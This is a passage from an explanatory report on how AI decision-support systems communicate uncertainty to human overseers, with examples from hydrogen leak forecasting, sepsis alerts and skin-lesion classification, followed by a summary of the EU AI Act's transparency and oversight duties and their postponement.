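*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes a display that links forecasts to actions for operators who oversee the hydrogen refuelling of ships. If gas leaks into a closed space, the system forecasts how its concentration will develop. While the forecast stays well below the flammability limit (4% hydrogen in air), the operator continues normal monitoring. If the forecast approaches the limit, the display recommends measures such as slower refuelling, ventilation or sprinklers. If the measured concentration reaches the limit, a conventional shutdown system that does not depend on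 AI stops the operation.

When a forecast is uncertain, Flehmig and colleagues advise starting a safety measure rather than waiting. That makes sense when precautions cost far less than a shutdown or an explosion, but it could lead to many precautions. In tests on recorded and simulated leaks, the average error was 2.5 percentage points when the system had to estimate the leak rate itself, and the 95% ranges averaged about 13 points wide. Both are large compared with a limit of 4%. Flehmig and colleagues recommend involving operators in development or training them to interpret the uncertainty. If neither is done, they recommend having the system flag unreliable forecasts.

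For the skin clinic, a complete message might read: "This photograph is unlike those used to train the classifier. Of 200 similar warnings at this clinic last year, 30 were followed by a wrong diagnosis. Take a new photograph or refer the patient."

The message must also reach someone who can act on it. COMPOSER's alerts went to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of the field, describes the choice of recipient, the threshold and the number of alerts as central to whether a system works, but finds that studies address them inconsistently.

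### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers (the organisations that use a system) instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups and help deployers interpret the output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an uncertainty signal with each answer, so a provider could report only the system's overall accuracy and give the operator no warning about a particular case.

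These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
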